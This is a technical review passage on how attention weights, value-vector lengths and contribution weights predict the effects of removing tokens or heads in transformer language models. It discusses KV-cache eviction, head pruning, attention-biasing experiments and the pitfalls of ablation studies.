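Weighting by vector length and comparing by log-ratios look like rival corrections, but for some comparisons they give the same answer. Let $n_j$ be the length of token $j$'s projected value vector. Multiplying each attention weight by this length and rescaling gives

$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,n_j}{\sum_m a_{im}\,n_m}, \qquad \log\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ik}} = \log\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} + \log\frac{n_j}{n_k}$$

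The last term does not depend on the query. For a second query $i'$ in the same head and text, it is therefore identical, and subtraction removes it:

$$\log\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ik}} - \log\frac{w_{i'j}}{w_{i'k}} = \log\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} - \log\frac{a_{i'j}}{a_{i'k}}$$

The Aitchison distance depends only on these differences, so value weighting doesn't change it as long as both queries can attend to the same tokens. The same is true of the content distance. Value weighting effectively adds $\log n_j$ to token $j$'s score in both rows, so the added term cancels when one row is subtracted from the other.

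Suppose a second query gives the sink, A and B weights of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. Its Aitchison distance from the first row is 1.99, both before and after multiplying both rows by the lengths 0.1, 1 and 3. Cosine similarity changes slightly, from 0.756 to 0.773.

The cancellation fails between heads, because each head has its own value and output matrices. If two heads both give the sink, A and B weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the distance between the heads is 0. If the vector lengths are 0.1, 1 and 3 in one head and 0.1, 3 and 1 in the other, value weighting raises that distance to 1.55. The cancellation also fails between prompts, because the same word can have a different vector in each. It fails for contribution weights too, because the multiplier includes the angle to the output, and the output changes with the query.

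A researcher therefore doesn't need to choose between the two corrections when comparing how one head treats two queries in a document, but does when comparing heads or asking which token in a single row matters most.

### Two ways to remove a token

An experimenter can remove a token from a head by setting its value vector to zero and leaving the attention weights alone. The output then loses $a_{ij}u_j$, so the size of the change is exactly weight times length. The alternative is to mask the token, which means that the head can no longer attend to it and the other weights grow to fill the row. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the resulting change in the output:

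$$\Delta o_i = \frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{ij}}\,(o_i - u_j)$$

The two methods rank the tokens in the example differently.

| Size of the change in the output | Sink | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the token's value vector | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mask the token and rescale the rest | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The sink matters least when the experimenter zeroes its vector and most when they mask it, because masking multiplies the weights of A and B by five. In this row, masking happens to give the same order as attention. A claim that a measure "predicts the effect of removing a token" therefore needs to specify the kind of removal.

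A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and this store grows with the text, so engineers discard some of them to save memory. To decide which tokens to discard, Zhang, Gurses and colleagues add up the squared size of the change that masking causes, described above, over several recent queries. On two sets of long-text tasks, with 5% or 10% of the store kept, their method was more accurate than the alternatives they tested, including ones that rank tokens by attention alone.

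*CAOTE* (2025) uses a similar score and shows that including the value vectors can change which token the model discards. In the example, masking B changes the output least, so B would be discarded first. If B's vector were (0, 4) instead of (0, 3), masking B would change the output by 0.20 and masking A would change it by 0.17. A would then be discarded first, even though it has three times B's attention.

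Scoring tokens one at a time ignores that the effects of removing them can cancel or reinforce each other. When Zhang, Gurses and colleagues checked every possible choice in small groups of tokens, their method's choice typically changed the output by at most 1.16 times the minimum. These formulas describe only the immediate change in one head, so experiments are needed to determine whether the model's predictions depend on that change.

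### Removing tokens from trained models

Cunningham and Cirone tested four measures on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. In each head, they scored each token by averaging a measure over the token's own position and all later ones. They then zeroed the value vectors of either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring fraction of tokens in every layer, letting the effects carry through to later layers. With a good measure, zeroing the top tokens' vectors should greatly increase perplexity, and zeroing the bottom tokens' vectors should barely affect it.

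The measures were attention weight, weight times length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. On school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in all four models at every removal rate, and attention weights did worst. Multiplying by length helped, dividing by the output's length helped a little more, and including direction helped the most. The order was much the same on educational web pages, with a partial exception in DeepSeek-7B when the top tokens were removed.

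Llama-3.1-8B kept its original accuracy with more of the lowest-scoring tokens removed when tokens were scored by contribution weights than when they were scored by the other measures. The tests included MMLU and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage.

Zeroing a value vector favors any measure that takes the vector into account, so attention weights did poorly partly because of how the test works. Comparing contribution weights with weight times length is more informative. Weight times length is exactly the size of the immediate change in the head's output, yet contribution weights predicted the damage better. Evidently both the direction and the size of the change affect later layers.

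The small gain from dividing by the output's length is harder to interpret. Cunningham and Cirone suggest it reflects each head's influence on the whole layer. But at any one position, the division scales all tokens in all heads of the layer by the same amount, so it can change the ranking only by changing how much each position counts in the average.

Cunningham and Cirone's main results exclude sinks, which they identify as tokens whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start marker's vector. In a separate test that allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contribution weights did more gradual damage. They count this against attention, arguing that sinks carry no meaning and that attention wrongly ranks them as critical.

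By the test's standard, though, a measure succeeds if removing its top tokens does a lot of damage, so attention would score best in this version. Contribution weights rank sinks low even though the models depend on them. The opposite test shows the same weakness. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks that most of the measures rated as unimportant, deteriorated early when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed. The experiments therefore support using contribution weights to identify which content tokens matter, but not to judge whether a model needs its sinks.

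### Removing whole heads

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding attention heads that do nothing on a given input. They set the outputs of the heads selected for each input to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families.

The most reliable score for identifying inactive heads was the average length of a head's output, relative to the other heads in its layer. It ranked first in 8 models and among the top three in 13. On average, more than 12% of heads could be zeroed while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. A score based on attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. One reason is that a head can also produce a short output by spreading its attention over several tokens with short value vectors, without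 attending mostly to any one of them.

As in the token experiments, what a head adds predicts the effect of removing it better than where it attends does. This doesn't show that the same heads can be removed without harm on other kinds of text, since a head that is inactive on exam questions may be active on computer code.

Papamichalis and Ruane tried to find heads that duplicate other heads. They measured the distance from each head's average attention row to that of its nearest neighbor, removed the heads with the smallest distances, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table shows the results of removing 20% of heads in six of the nine language models. The random columns show the results of removing two arbitrary selections of the same size.

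| Model | Perplexity before | Jensen–Shannon, sink kept | Jensen–Shannon, sink dropped | Content distance | Random 1 | Random 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 187 | 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 39 | 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 112 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 30 | 35 |
| GPT-2 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 105 | 314 | 171 |
| Pythia-410M | 32.4 | 75.2 | 136 | 195 | 69 | 71 |
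| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 378 | 54 | 47 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, choosing which heads to remove with a measure that included the attention sink did far more damage than removing heads at random. Excluding the sink avoided most of that damage, with or without log-ratios. The full Aitchison distance, which includes the sink, did as badly as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with a perplexity of 2,480. But in GPT-2 and all five Pythia models, including the sink worked better than using the content distance, which excludes it. Across all ten models and three levels of removal, random selection beat the content distance in half of the cases.

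The procedure can remove both heads in a near-duplicate pair, because each has a very close neighbor, and this may explain some of these failures. Papamichalis and Ruane tried a second version that compares heads only within a layer and keeps one of each such pair. The content distance was then the best criterion in the two Llama models and Qwen, with perplexities of 45.0, 23.4 and 26.9. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Jensen–Shannon divergence without the sink gave 2,642, so log-ratios made a large difference in that model. In GPT-2, however, the content distance gave 449, with wide variation between runs.

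Log-ratios also made the selection of heads stable in only some respects. Changing the temperature of the content scores altered none of the heads selected by the content distance, but up to 38% of those selected by the Jensen–Shannon divergence without the sink. When the text sample changed, however, the heads selected by the second version of the content distance overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.77, compared with 0.92 to 1.00 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the sink.

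The average size of the sink does not explain which approach works, since GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same average share, 0.68, and opposite results. Papamichalis and Ruane noticed that variation between heads separates the nine language models. The coefficient of variation of the sink's share is at most 0.36 in the Llama and Qwen models and at least 0.42 in GPT-2 and Pythia. The share may distinguish heads with different functions if it varies widely, but it is little help in identifying which heads are alike if they all have similar sinks.

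They turned this into a rule and fixed its predictions for three other models before removing any heads.

| Model | Variation in the sink's share | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.51 | Keep the sink | Correct |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.42 | None, too close to the boundary | Keeping the sink worked best |
| OPT-125M | 0.28 | Use the content distance | Wrong |

In OPT-125M, the criterion that compared heads within layers and kept the sink raised perplexity the least, from 46.7 to 57.1. The content distance raised it to 59.2 in the first version and 68.5 in the second. One success, one abstention and one failure are not enough to recommend the rule, and Papamichalis and Ruane present it only as a description of the original nine models.

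A more basic problem is that attention rows don't show what a head adds. Two heads might attend to the same tokens, with one copying a name and the other recording whether it is singular or plural. Neither is redundant, but any distance between their attention rows would be close to zero. Papamichalis and Ruane leave value-weighted distances to future work. As the derivation above shows, those distances could change which heads look alike, but two vectors of the same length can still carry different information.

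### Raising the attention on chosen tokens

Changing attention scores is the most direct test of whether allocation affects behavior. Dangal and Shakya tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a clause. They added a constant of up to 2 to the scores of these function words in every head and layer, before the softmax.

Adding 2 to the attention scores of function words raised average attention at function-word positions five tokens back from 0.0113 to 0.0131 (16%) in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 (24%) in Llama-3.2-1B. The change looks much larger as a log-ratio, because adding 2 to a token's score multiplies the ratio between its weight and that of any unbiased token by 7.4, at least in the first layer, before the change affects later queries. Shares can rise by much less because the same bonus doesn't raise one function word's score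 relative to another's, and a token that already has most of the attention has little left to gain.

| Model | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement (0.33 percentage points at best) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Better at short distances (up to 2.82 points), worse at long ones (up to 1.53 points) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worse (up to 5.03 points) |

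The gains and losses in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes the model's processing without controlling it.

This conclusion is less secure because the weights must sum to one, so the experiment could not raise attention on function words without lowering it on other tokens. If A is a function word in the example at the start of this section, adding 2 to its score changes the weights of the sink, A and B from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.41, 0.57 and 0.03. The sink and B both lose about half their weight. Any benefit from the extra attention on A could be offset by harm from the reduced attention on B, or from the sink's lower weight, which lets more content into the output. A cleaner experiment would take the extra weight from one chosen group of tokens and keep the sink's share fixed.

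Dangal and Shakya acknowledge several other limits. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90, where the sink may have absorbed the change. They ran each Llama model with only two random seeds, so they call the harm in the 3B model preliminary. They also applied the same bias to every head, which could have disrupted specialized heads while helping others. All the models had at most 3.2 billion parameters.

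Another of their experiments inserted commas between neighboring content words, approximating clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. They argue that function words help by accumulating information, not by receiving attention. But the random words were also inserted at random positions, so position may explain some of the difference.

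Dangal and Shakya also tested whether the decline of attention with distance predicts how well a model retrieves a fact. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and a model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention declines more steeply in Llama, which should predict its worse retrieval, but Dangal and Shakya say the result is the opposite of what attention would predict.

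The results within each model are better evidence for the paper's conclusion. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, average attention fell sharply in both models, but success rose from 36.0% to 84.0% in OPT and from 35.5% to 58.5% in Llama. Even this comparison is imperfect, because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

### Whether removal itself disrupts the model

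Removing part of a model's input or computation can put the model in a state that never arose in training. Performance may then drop because that state is unusual rather than because the removed part was important.

Both ways of removing a token carry this risk. Zeroing many value vectors leaves much of the attention on vectors that add nothing, so outputs may become unusually short. Masking keeps the total weight at one but can make outputs unusually long. In the example at the start of this section, masking the sink lengthens the output from 0.17 to 1.06. The collapse Cunningham and Cirone saw after removing sinks could therefore have happened because later layers cannot handle the resulting vectors, even if the sinks carried no information about the text.

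Replacing words in the prompt with other plausible words disrupts it less than deleting them, but the replacements may carry some of the same information and so make the original words look less important than they are. *ICE* (2026) used both methods to test whether the words an explanation highlights affect a model's predictions, and the results differed by up to 44 percentage points. Of 56 English test set-ups that used deletion, 18 gave results that the paper calls anti-faithful compared with random baselines.

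A random baseline shows how much damage comes from removing the same number of tokens at random. Cunningham and Cirone compared their four measures with one another but did not include a random ranking, so their results show which measures do better than others, not how much better than chance any of them is.

Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text's tokens were kept or, in the opposite test, removed. They suggest that a model may need more context to do the task, or that the methods may rank the top tokens in the wrong order.

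Blanking out a token removes its content and also makes the model redistribute its attention. If the experimenter freezes the attention weights from the original run, only the first effect remains. This is better for finding out what the model used on the original text. To predict how the model will respond to a changed text, it is better to let it recalculate the weights.

A measure that predicts the effect of one kind of change may not predict the effect of another. Value Zeroing, one of the methods Huang and Chan tested, scores each token by zeroing its representation and measuring the effect, which requires many extra runs of the model. When they judged the scores by blanking out input tokens and letting the model recalculate its attention, Value Zeroing did hardly better than the last layer's raw attention weights. Averaged over five datasets, the two methods' results differed by at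 most 0.009 on either test in either model.
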